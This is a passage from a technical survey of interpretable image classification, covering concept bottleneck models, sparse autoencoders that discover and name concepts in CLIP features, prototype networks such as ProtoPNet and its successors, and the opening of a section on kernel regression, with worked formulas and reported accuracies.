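The preprint, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), reported almost the same ImageNet accuracy for the gate with learned offsets (79.0%), but only 21 active concepts. The count also rose between the two versions for Places365, from 51 to 162, but fell for CUB, from 81 to 61. The gate greatly reduces the number of active concepts in both versions, but the exact number evidently depends on the details of training.

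The difference also matters less to a reader than the last column suggests, because someone who asks why a photograph was classified as a tiger needs only the concepts that contribute to the tiger score. On ImageNet, about nine concepts made up 95% of the contributions to the predicted class's score without a gate, and about five did so with the gate for the highest values. On Places365, the number fell from 46 to 25.

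As with VLG-CBM, random directions are less likely to match the accuracy of meaningful ones when few concepts are active. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced their discovered concepts with random ones, accuracy dropped quickly as they lowered k, whereas the model stayed accurate with far fewer discovered concepts. The selective model's accuracy therefore depends on which directions it uses, although this doesn't prove that people can understand them.

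### Removing a saw blade and changing a weight

Schrodi and colleagues manually erased parts of pictures to test whether the concepts respond to the right ones. One concept, represented by image crops of saw blades, had a similarity of about 0.5 to a photograph of a chainsaw. Erasing the blade removed about half of that similarity, leaving about 0.25. When they erased an ostrich's head and neck, three related concepts dropped out of the five most similar to the picture. These are a few selected examples.

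The researchers also checked whether the five most important concepts for each of 11 example photographs were visible in the photograph. For their selective model, 49 of the 55 concepts were visible, compared with 14 for the label-free bottleneck and 16 for VLG-CBM. For a photograph of a broom near a lake, one of the label-free model's concepts was "mellow, flute-like sound". Ten people with a background in machine learning compared explanations for 200 photographs and preferred the selective model's in about two thirds of cases. However, the researchers had corrected or written some of that model's concept descriptions. Of 100 randomly chosen concepts they examined, 12 responded to several unrelated things.

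Because the head is linear, a wrong prediction can also be traced to particular weights. Schrodi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, three misclassified photographs with their main concepts and asked which weights to change. In one, the classifier had mistaken a tench, a kind of fish, for an eel, with scores of 7.05 for "tench" and 7.71 for "eel". The most important concept for "tench" had a weight of 0.34 and contributed 5.27 to its score. GPT-4o divided the gap of 0.66 by 5.27 and proposed raising the weight by 0.125.

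This calculation is wrong, because 5.27 is already the product of the weight and the concept's value. The value must be about 15.5, so an increase of 0.043 would have closed the gap. The researchers had noticed that some proposed changes were too strong, so they searched for a suitable fraction of each one. Half of the proposed change corrected the tench error and raised accuracy on the test images from 79.322% to 79.328%. The other two edits also worked without lowering accuracy. Such an edit changes the rule for every later photograph, unlike an intervention on one image. Three successes don't show how well this kind of edit works in general.

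### Naming a direction after finding it

The selective model represents each concept by the image crops that match it best. To give discovered concepts names automatically, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, search for them in the features of CLIP. They train a sparse autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images, without using any class labels. It first turns a feature vector z into amounts u and then turns these back into an approximate feature vector ẑ:

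u = max(0, W_E z)

ẑ = W_D u

Training adjusts the weights W_E and W_D to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ u_j

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most amounts to zero. Each column of W_D is the direction of one concept. The method names each concept by choosing, from the 20,000 most common English words, the one whose CLIP text vector has the highest cosine similarity to that direction. A sparse linear head then predicts the class from the amounts.

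The penalty has a side effect, which *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls shrinkage.

If an image contains 3 units of a concept whose direction has a length of 1, the loss for assigning that concept an amount u is (3 − u)² + λu, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss is lowest at u = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the autoencoder outputs 2.8 instead of 3. Many later autoencoders avoid this underestimate by keeping a fixed number of the largest amounts, but *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that this is rigid, since a plain image then gets as many concepts as a crowded one.

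A single dictionary of concepts was used for four classification tasks. With the same CLIP backbone, a classification head using these concepts reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a head using the original features and 75.4% for a label-free concept bottleneck model. On Places365, the heads using the concepts and the original features both reached 55.1%.

The concepts' names were less reliable than the classifier's accuracy. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that activated each concept most strongly and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the concept's name fitted them. The concepts did much better than CLIP's individual features on both questions. But when even the nearest word was far from a concept's direction, the images often had nothing recognisable in common. For other concepts, the images were consistent but the name fitted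 poorly.

Some poor names come from gaps in the vocabulary. Two concepts were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave the concepts different names. Without the word "bridge", the nearest words were "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. A person who saw only "lisbon" in an explanation would be unlikely to guess that it meant a suspension bridge.

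A larger vocabulary does not help when CLIP does not distinguish related properties. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so "tail" gets a high score even for photographs that show only a cat's face. The word nearest to a direction may therefore name something that usually appears with the property the direction represents.

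Another approach is to show a language model the images that activate a concept and ask what they have in common. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), this is the most common method for large dictionaries, which can have more than 100,000 concepts. When Schrodi and colleagues tried it, GPT-4o gave many good descriptions, but it also gave "motorcycle racing" for a set of crops that included a baseball player and a cyclist. They suspected the concept was safety equipment.

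Concept names matter most when someone uses them to change a model. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on Waterbirds, whose training images always show land birds on land and water birds on water. When they kept only the concepts related to birds, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds in front of water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds in front of land. When they removed the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell from 82.8% to 60.8%. The names were evidently good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, a much easier task than telling one kind of wing from another.

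### Concepts that contain other concepts

Sparsity can also cause a general concept to disappear when a more specific one is present. Suppose a picture of a leatherback turtle consists of one unit of "turtle" and one unit of "leathery shell", with directions at right angles. Using both adds 2 to the sparsity penalty, while a single direction for "leatherback turtle" adds only √2 (about 1.41), so training favours the single direction. The "turtle" concept is then zero for this turtle but active for other turtles. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates this effect with artificial data in which the true concepts are known.

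The remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct the feature vector several times, first from a small group of concepts and then from larger groups that include the earlier ones:

loss = Σ_l ‖z − ẑ(first l concepts)‖²

The smallest group has to describe every image reasonably well on its own, so it tends to learn general concepts such as "turtle". The concepts added later supply the details.

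*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to patches, the small squares into which CLIP divides an image. It first smooths the patch features so that patches with similar content get similar vectors. Its dictionary has 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active in a typical patch. Because the method measures how much of each concept is in each patch, it also maps where each concept occurs in the image.

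The patches also show which concepts belong together. For concepts i and j, the method calculates

C_ij = (total amount of j in patches where i is also active) / (total amount of j in all patches)

If "turtle shell" has amounts of 4, 3 and 1 in three patches, and "turtle" is active in the first two, the share is (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1), or 7/8. When this share exceeds a chosen threshold, "turtle" becomes a parent of "turtle shell". Comparing patches prevents the method from making "field" a parent of "cow" just because cows often stand in fields.

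These relations help name the concepts. A later concept in a Matryoshka autoencoder represents only what its parents leave out, so its direction may not be close to any sensible word. The method therefore adds the parents' directions to it before looking for the nearest word. For example, adding the direction for "turtle" to the one for "leathery shell" may give a direction close to "leatherback turtle".

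In a study of about 1,000 concepts, people rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent. In another test, Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to describe concepts in one or two words. The automatic names were closer to these descriptions than randomly chosen names were, but this is a weak comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that naming still needs improvement. They also used the language model GPT-5.5 to judge which of two related concepts was the parent, and its answers matched the method's in about 80% of cases.

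### Concepts cut out of pictures

Square patches are cut without regard to the objects in the picture. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a segmentation model to find meaningful regions, such as a bird's leg or a whole bird on a branch. It crops a rectangle around each region, computes the crop's CLIP vector and groups the vectors into 2,048 clusters with k-means. The centre of each cluster is a concept, and a linear head predicts the class from an image's similarity to all the centres.

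Clustering cut-outs avoids the main weakness of k-means, which is that it assigns each item to only one cluster. One photograph supplies many cut-outs, each of which can belong to a different cluster, and the classifier can use all the concepts at once. The method needs only 50 images per class to find concepts for ImageNet, or 4% of the training images. Finding the concepts and training the head takes between five minutes and two hours, depending on the size of the collection. One version uses a detector that searches for named parts, such as the bird parts of CUB, so it depends on a predefined list.

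The table compares the discovery methods on the same CLIP backbone, using figures that Wittenmayer and colleagues collected:

| | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on CLIP features | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| Rao and colleagues | 79.5% | 55.1% |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | 78.9% | 55.4% |
| Prasse and colleagues | 70.5% | 50.9% |

Concepts from cut-outs do worse on these large collections but better on specialised ones. With a larger CLIP backbone, they reached 81.8% accuracy on CUB, compared with 80.1% for a label-free bottleneck and 85.7% for the original features. They also lost less accuracy on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, embroidery and comics. The error rate of Prasse and colleagues' model rose from 21.1% to 48.5%, while that of the Discover-then-Name model rose from 16.4% to 55.2%.

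A concept that comes from an actual picture can still be absent from the picture it helps to classify. In one example, the model correctly recognised an ambulance, but its second most important concept was a stethoscope, which was not in the photograph. CLIP places the two close together because they belong to the same subject. Some concept names were also puzzling, such as "thirds" for ice hockey, probably because the game has three periods. Prasse and colleagues therefore advise users to rely more on the pictures than on the names.

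To test where the concepts respond, they placed each photograph in a two-by-two grid with three others and drew heat maps for its five main concepts. The correct photograph received 65% of the heat on Places365 but only 34% on CUB, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Similar birds share many properties, so some heat on the other three is legitimate, but the result is weak evidence that the concepts can be located in a particular bird.

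### How many concepts a task needs

All of these methods discover concepts, but none determines how many there should be. Alshami and colleagues list the settings of several such models, in which the number of concepts is usually a simple multiple of the number of features. For example, one autoencoder has 6,144 concepts because its designers chose eight times the length of CLIP's feature vector.

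A larger concept dictionary can improve accuracy but make individual concepts less consistent. When Wittenmayer and colleagues increased their dictionary from about 4,000 to about 16,000 concepts, accuracy on Places365 rose from 55.5% to 56.0%, but a score for how consistently each concept responds to similar image regions fell from 0.488 to 0.418.

In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) choose the number of concepts based on the task. Their method starts with a large dictionary of concepts from a sparse autoencoder. It also uses a teacher, an ordinary classifier trained on the same backbone. It selects concepts from the dictionary one at a time until a simple linear model, the student, predicts about as well as the teacher.

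In each round, the method finds the images for which the selected concepts reproduce the teacher's scores worst. It looks for regions that influence the teacher but not the student, and collects unused concepts that are active there. For each candidate, it compares the concept's amounts across all images, c_j, with the part of the teacher's scores that is still unexplained, R:

score_j = ‖c_jᵀ R‖ / ‖c_j‖

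Suppose the unexplained scores for one class are 2, 0 and 1 on three images. A candidate with amounts 1, 0 and 1 scores 3/√2, or 2.12. One that is equally active on all three images scores 3/√3, or 1.73. The method adds the first candidate, because its amounts follow the unexplained scores more closely, and then retrains the student.

After the selection, a final round of training repeatedly picks a random point in the order of discovery and switches off all concepts beyond it. This teaches the classifier to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so it can stop as soon as it is confident enough. In one set of examples, it needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with more than 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

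Stammer and colleagues tested this on six image collections with between 7 and 102 classes. The student matched the teacher on most and came within two percentage points on the others. On five of the six, a linear head on the whole dictionary used 16 to 60 times as many concepts as the student. Selecting concepts at random raised the average number required from 145 to 231 and widened the gap to the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

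The exception was a set of skin lesion images, for which the student needed 135 concepts to reach even 90% of its final accuracy. The teacher was also weak on this set. None of the six datasets has as many classes as CUB or ImageNet, so it is still unknown how few concepts would be enough for those two.

Stammer and colleagues name concepts using an automated agent that edits or generates images to test, for example, whether a concept responds to a colour or a shape. Such careful naming is practical for a short list of concepts but not for thousands. Nobody has yet checked how accurate the names are, and the researchers recommend that a person review them.

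The selection also cannot add a concept that the autoencoder failed to find, even if the teacher relies on it. Because the selection aims to reproduce the teacher, it reproduces the teacher's mistakes too. For example, if the teacher recognises water birds by the water behind them, a water concept will explain its scores well and be selected. A person reviewing a few dozen concepts has a fair chance of noticing this concept if its name mentions water.

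## Concepts and prototypes learned while the classifier trains

Some models learn concepts and the classifier together, so the features can change to suit both the task and the explanation. Methods that search a finished network for concepts can only find what the network has already learned. Joint training needs only class labels, but these alone don't ensure that the concepts make sense to people. Designers therefore add losses that serve as proxies for interpretability, such as a penalty when two concepts respond to the same thing.

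### Weights that depend on the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced self-explaining neural networks in 2018. One part of such a network turns an image x into a list of concept values c(x), and another part computes a weight for each value, θ(x). The class score is the sum of the products:

f(x) = θ(x) · c(x)

An ordinary linear head uses the same weights for every image, but a self-explaining network's weights can change from image to image. A curved beak can therefore strongly affect the score in one photograph and barely affect it in another. This flexibility can also make the explanation empty, because the weights alone would determine the score if every concept value were always 1.

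Sawada and Namamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, set out the losses that discourage this. One loss requires a decoder to rebuild the image from the concept values, so the values have to describe the image. A sparsity penalty keeps most values at zero for any one image, which favours diverse concepts over many that overlap. The stability loss is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

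where ∇f(x) is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value, and J(x) holds the same rates for the concept values. When a pixel changes, the score can change through the concepts or through the weights. The term θ(x)ᵀ J(x) is the part that comes through the concepts, so the loss measures the part that comes through the weights. It is zero if the weights stay constant under small changes to the image. If every concept value were always 1, J(x) would be zero and the loss would be as large as ∇f(x) itself.

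None of these losses ties the concepts to human vocabulary. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to look for radiologists' knee findings in a self-explaining network, the typical error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network and well above the bottleneck model's 0.53. Only the bottleneck model had been trained on labels for these findings, which gave it an advantage. The self-explaining network's concepts may still have been meaningful, but a clinician could not assume that they matched the radiologists' findings.

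The stability loss also needs a lot of memory. J(x) has a column for every pixel value, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Sawada and Namamura could not run the original design on CUB with a 32-gigabyte graphics processor. They calculated the rates with respect to the backbone's feature vector instead, which reduced J(x) to 1.4% of its original size. They also replaced the decoder with a small network that predicts whether a list of concept values and a feature vector belong to the same image. This version misclassified 19.1% of the CUB photographs.

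Their main model is a hybrid that adds unlabelled concepts to the 112 labelled ones. Its error was 18.3% with 16 unlabelled concepts and 17.7% with 144, compared with 19.9% for a joint bottleneck. The extra concepts may not account for all of the improvement, because the hybrid also computes its weights from the image, so information about the species can reach the score without passing through any concept. Because the weights come from the image, correcting the value for "black wings" doesn't change that concept's weight.

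### A region for each concept

In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, presented BotCL, which learns its concepts but uses the same class weights for every image. Each concept κ has a learned vector. A mechanism called slot attention compares this vector with the backbone's features at every position in the image. It produces a map a_κ of numbers between 0 and 1, which are high where the concept is present and close to 0 everywhere if it is absent. The concept value is

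t_κ = tanh(sum of a_κ over all positions)

The function tanh levels off at 1. A map whose entries sum to 0.1 gives a value of 0.10, and one whose entries sum to 2 gives 0.96. A linear layer without a bias then computes the class scores from these values alone, so the image affects the scores only through which concepts are present.

The total loss for photographs, with the default weights, is

L = L_class + 0.1 L_contrast + 0.01 L_consistent + 0.05 L_distinct + 0.1 L_binary

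L_class is the usual classification loss. L_contrast compares the concept values of two images after rescaling them to run from −1 to 1. For example, if one image has the values (1, 1, 0) and another has (0, 1, 1), the rescaled lists are (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), and their dot product is −1. The sigmoid function turns this into a 27% probability that the images belong to the same class. The loss is 1.31 if they do and 0.31 if they don't, so training gives images of the same class similar concept values.

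BotCL computes L_consistent and L_distinct from the average features in each concept's region, weighted by the map. L_consistent is low when a concept's averages are similar across the images that contain it, and L_distinct is low when different concepts have different averages. L_binary pushes each concept value towards 0 or 1. For handwritten digits, where each stroke has a typical position, Wang and colleagues also tried replacing L_contrast with a loss for reconstructing the image from the concept values.

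L_contrast has a drawback similar to that of CUB's species-wide labels. It favours a concept that is "present" in every photograph of a crow, even those where the relevant part is hidden.

The table compares BotCL with other models that Wang and colleagues trained. The photographs come from CUB and the first 200 classes of ImageNet, and BotCL used 50 concepts for each dataset.

| | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | Handwritten digits |
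|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% |
| Self-explaining network | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% |
| BotCL, rebuilding the image | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |
| BotCL, contrasting pairs | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% |

BotCL slightly outperformed the ordinary network on photographs, but did worse than it when there were more than 200 classes. The user also has to choose the number of concepts for each image collection. Accuracy falls if there are too few, and training tends to fail if there are too many.

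Some of the classifier's accuracy came from information beyond whether each concept was present or absent. When Wang and colleagues gave L_binary more weight, accuracy fell, which they explain by the loss of extra information in the continuous values, such as the size of a concept's region. This is the same kind of leakage that occurs in a soft bottleneck. L_consistent and L_distinct hardly affected accuracy on photographs, so accuracy can't show whether they improve the concepts.

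A test with artificial images gives better evidence. The images contained 15 shapes, of which only five determined the class. With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.93 for covering the five relevant shapes and 0.74 for purity, which is high when each concept covers only one shape. K-means clustering of the features scored 0.82 for coverage and 0.98 for purity. Training for the task produced concepts that covered more of the relevant shapes but often mixed several together. BotCL still classified 99.8% of the images correctly, compared with 74.7% for k-means.

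In the user study, 30 people looked at each CUB concept as a set of images with the region highlighted. They chose phrases for it from a prepared list or answered that none fitted. They found a suitable phrase 87% of the time, compared with 95% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two people chose exactly the same phrases 53% of the time for the concepts, 60% for the hand-marked regions and 20% for the scribbles. People evidently recognised something in most of the concept regions and often agreed about it, but the concepts were less clearly different from one another. Their descriptions overlapped by 0.55 on one measure, close to the 0.57 for random scribbles, although even the hand-marked regions scored 0.51.

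### Comparing parts of photographs

A prototype network explains its decision by showing parts of training photographs that resemble parts of the photograph being classified. A birdwatcher might similarly say that a bird's head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's, without listing the properties that make them alike. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet.

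ProtoPNet's backbone produces a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. The network also learns ten prototypes for every class, each a vector of the same length. It calculates the squared distance d² between a prototype and all 49 patches, keeps the smallest, and turns it into a similarity:

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, for example, the similarity is about 9.2 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities.

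Suppose that there are only two features and two prototypes per class, and that a photograph shows a head at (0.9, 0.2) and a wing at (0.3, 0.8). The results might be:

| Prototype | Vector | Closest patch | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow head | (0.7, 0.2) | head | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Crow wing | (0.3, 0.7) | wing | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Gull head | (0.9, 0.6) | head | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| Gull wing | (0.6, 0.9) | wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |

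If every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the crow scores 7.86 and the gull 4.38, which gives the crow a probability of 97%. The explanation consists of the two crow prototypes, the patches that matched them and the amount each prototype added to the crow's score. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to that species' head prototype and 4.4 to its wing prototype.

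### From a learned vector to a real patch

Training starts with the backbone and the prototypes, while the weights in the last layer stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for all others. The loss is the classification loss plus two terms:

L = L_class + λ₁ (distance to the nearest prototype of the right class) − λ₂ (distance to the nearest prototype of any other class)

Both distances are squared and averaged over the training images. The λ₁ term pulls some patch of each crow photograph towards a crow prototype, and the λ₂ term pushes all of that photograph's patches away from gull prototypes. A feature that crows and gulls share therefore makes a poor prototype for either.

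A vector learned in this way doesn't come from any photograph. ProtoPNet therefore replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, a step called projection, so that the picture shown to the user is the source of the vector the network uses. It then refits the last layer with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero, which makes the network rely less on evidence of the form "this is a crow because it doesn't look like a gull".

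Projection can change predictions. If the nearest real patch to the crow wing prototype is at (0.4, 0.7), d² in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the similarity falls from 4.61 to 3.93. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives projection if the prototypes move little and the leading class is far enough ahead. With m prototypes per class, the required lead is

2m ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

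where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that helps to set how far the prototypes may move. The product in the brackets is always above 2, so ten prototypes per class require a lead of more than 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. The leading class must then be about a million times as probable as the next one. The proof therefore covers only extremely confident predictions.

*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) trained ProtoPNet with and without projection. Skipping projection raised accuracy from 79.2% to 79.8% on CUB, and from 86.1% to 89.9% on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models. Without projection, the average cosine similarity between a prototype and the nearest real patch was about 0.94, so the picture shown for a prototype approximates what the network uses.

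Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on six backbones. On CUB, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below it. With DenseNet-121, ProtoPNet reached 80.2% and the ordinary network 80.5%. ProtoPNet needs no labels for parts such as beaks or wings, but these results, its best known, are for photographs cropped to the bird using boxes that people had drawn. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets reached only 73% to 76% individually and 80.8% when their scores were added together.

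### Close in feature space, different to the eye

The explanation "this looks like that" assumes that patches with similar feature vectors also look similar to people, but the loss does not require this. If a car door had the feature vector (0.3, 0.7), it could replace the crow wing in the example without changing any score.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated this with networks that represent birds using only car prototypes. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) cite that work and two earlier studies as evidence that people usually can't predict the similarity scores, and they call the resulting interpretability deceptive. The car prototypes required deliberate manipulation, because ordinary projection uses only patches from the prototype's own class. But a patch from a photograph of a crow can still show a branch instead of the bird. Chen and colleagues found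 that some prototypes mostly matched background, and they automatically remove those whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes.

Image changes that people hardly notice can also affect how prototypes match. According to the review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), noise and JPEG compression artefacts can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a benchmark that slightly alters images and measures how the prototypes respond. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, and the locations of its best matches often moved.

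One reply to the objection is that the similarity scores, however strange, determine the prediction, so a prototype explanation is in this sense more faithful than a picture found after training. But the explanations from the bird network with car prototypes are faithful in the same sense, and they are useless to a person. Explanations that use random words in a vision-language bottleneck have the same problem.

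Chen and colleagues also give examples where the patches nearest to a prototype all show the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross, and write that this is generally true. Later measurements give this claim less support. Janusz and colleagues list purity scores, which measure how consistently a prototype's patches show the same labelled body part. ProtoPNet scored 0.46 out of 1 on test images, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, scored 0.14.

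Training for visual consistency is a more convincing reply. PIP-Net (2023) adds a training stage without labels to align its prototypes with recognisable parts, and it scored 0.93 for purity. It also adapted the whole backbone and used a finer grid of 28 by 28 patches. A version with the usual 7 by 7 grid and a largely frozen backbone scored only 0.34. PIP-Net gains consistency but loses one of ProtoPNet's safeguards, because it doesn't tie its prototypes to particular training patches.

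Even when two patches look alike, the match doesn't show which features they share. A black wing may match another because of its colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation of ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. LucidPPN separates these features within the network, with one branch for colour and another for shape and texture. It reached 81.5% accuracy on CUB, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net on the same backbone.

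### One prototype per decision

ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for CUB, and all ten contribute to the class's score. Several successors use fewer. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes, and ProtoPool lets classes share them. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, ProtoPShare reached 74.7% accuracy on CUB with 400 prototypes, and ProtoPool reached 80.3% with 202.

ProtoSolo, Peng and colleagues' model, keeps ten prototypes per class but scores each class using only the prototype most similar to the image, so explaining a score takes only one picture. In one example, a photograph of a Laysan albatross had a similarity of 4.99 to its best albatross prototype and 1.92 to its best western gull prototype. The corresponding weights turned these similarities into scores of 15.89 and 5.11.

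This simplicity reduces accuracy on birds. When Peng and colleagues applied the one-prototype rule to ProtoPNet, its accuracy on CUB fell from 79.2% to 72.4%. Their own model, ProtoSolo, recovers some of the loss by using prototypes that each describe one feature across the whole 7 by 7 grid, rather than all the features at one position as in ProtoPNet. ProtoSolo also omits projection. It reached 74.9% on CUB and 89.5% on Stanford Cars, where the original ProtoPNet reached 86.1%. Peng and colleagues say its accuracy matches that of the best interpretable models, but this is true only on Stanford Cars.

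The new comparison also makes the pictures harder to interpret. ProtoSolo compares each prototype with the grids of all 64 features and keeps the best match, so a feature that responds to beaks and one that responds to feet would match equally well if they were active in the same positions to the same degree.

### A fixed vocabulary of patches

ProtoQuant, from Janusz and colleagues, learns prototypes in two stages without changing the backbone, so it is close to concept discovery in a finished network. In the first stage, it assigns every patch to the most similar vector in a codebook and moves that vector towards the patch, without using class labels. The codebook usually has ten times as many vectors as there are classes. In the second stage, it learns a non-negative weight for each vector and class, so every part of the explanation is evidence for a class.

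With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy on CUB, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary network. It also works on ImageNet, where many prototype networks do poorly. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it reached 77.9% there, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network and 67.8% for InfoDisent, another prototype model that keeps the backbone frozen.

These results depend on long explanations. When Janusz and colleagues limited a CUB model to the ten strongest prototypes per class, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and further training raised it to 86.1%. Accuracy fell similarly when Wong and colleagues cut an ordinary head to its ten largest weights per class.

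ProtoQuant was much more stable than ProtoPNet when images changed slightly. Its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.4 points with a vision transformer, a backbone that relates all patches of an image to one another. However, the locations of the matches moved almost as much with the transformer as they did in ProtoPNet. Janusz and colleagues suspect that the method for drawing the locations caused this movement, but it is a problem for users who rely on the drawings whatever the cause.

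Stability doesn't guarantee that a prototype has one clear meaning. ProtoQuant's purity was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's. ProtoQuant's vectors settle among the patches assigned to them and may not match any single patch, so users see the nearest examples instead.

### Prototypes chosen before training

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate stages by fixing the prototypes in advance. Each class has its own five channels. At every position in the image, a softmax over the channels of all classes makes their values add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. OPAL then takes each channel's highest value across the image, rescales the resulting vector to length 1, and compares it with a fixed target for each class. The target has equal values in that class's five channels and zeros elsewhere.

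The distance to a target depends only on the sum of the five values for that class. OPAL therefore predicts the class whose channels have the largest total, and the explanation shows the five places where those channels were strongest. Training adjusts the backbone to produce the right totals, using only the classification loss.

This is simpler than ProtoPNet, but each prototype is now a numbered channel rather than a reference example. The pictures shown with it mark where that channel responds in other images of the class, and OPAL doesn't compare the new photograph with any of them. Classes can't share channels, so OPAL has no single concept of "black wings" that applies to both crows and ravens.

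The table gives accuracy for the three models, with the ordinary network from the same paper where there is one. ProtoSolo used cropped photographs.

| Model | Backbone | CUB | Ordinary network | Cars | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSolo | ResNet-50 | 74.9% | | 89.5% | |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% |

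OPAL did at least as well as the ordinary network in 39 of 45 combinations of backbone and image collection. But on two collections, the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny trained by Carretero and colleagues was more than four points less accurate than the one trained by Janusz and colleagues, which beat OPAL on both. OPAL's gains may therefore be smaller against a better-trained network.

When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between channels, accuracy on CUB fell from 85.6% to 82.0% and more of the prototypes became redundant. They also compared their method with MCPNet (2024), which trains in one stage too but learns concept prototypes at several levels of the network. MCPNet reached 83.5% on CUB, and Carretero and colleagues argue that its prototypes are too abstract to show which part of an image the model relies on.

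### Splitting a feature that has several meanings

A model whose classes share features has the opposite problem, because one feature may have to be used for very different classes. *QPM* (2025) describes a classifier that uses just five features for each class. An ordinary network is first trained with a loss that encourages diverse features. An optimisation step then selects a small set of features and assigns them to classes, and further training adapts the features to these classes. A class's score is the sum of its five features, which is easy to interpret as long as each feature has one meaning.

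Norrenbrock and colleagues found that many features respond to more than one concept. In one bird model, a feature responded to both white seabirds and sparrows, so a photograph of a gull also raised the scores of sparrows that used this feature. Their MonoQPM splits such features without retraining the network. For each feature, it collects the training images of the classes that use it and records how active the earlier layers are. It reduces each image's record to one number, chosen to separate the classes, and groups these numbers into clusters. Each cluster becomes a concept, and each class keeps only the concepts that its images belong to. The method found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature on CUB and 4.9 on ImageNet.

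To check the splits, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained models on a mixture of CUB and Stanford Cars. Some features were used for both birds and cars, and with the convolutional backbones MonoQPM separated the two in every case. This test is easy because the compression step uses class labels and birds differ greatly from cars. For real datasets, the researchers measured how many classes the model must list to include the right one at a given rate. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's lists were 66% as long as the original model's when both included the right class 88% of the time.

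MonoQPM never changes the most probable class, so it has the same accuracy as the model it starts from. It can do this because it decides which concept is present by checking which of the feature's classes scores highest. If a gull scores highest, the shared feature counts as "white seabird", and if a sparrow does, it counts as "sparrow". The concept named in an explanation therefore depends partly on the prediction being explained.

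## Predicting by kernel regression over labelled images

Kernel regression predicts a new image's label by averaging the labels of stored images, giving more weight to those most similar to the new image. It compares whole images, so it does not have to learn which parts to compare, as prototype networks do, and it needs no concepts. The explanation is the list of stored images with their weights. Anyone can look at the list without first learning a vocabulary of concepts, but it does not show what the images have in common.

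### A weighted average of known answers

The method is decades older than deep learning. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, studied how well it approximates a regression curve as the number of examples grows, and Geoffrey Watson proposed the same estimator in the same year. To predict a value for a new input x from examples x_i with known values y_i, it computes

estimate(x) = Σ K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ K(x, x_i)

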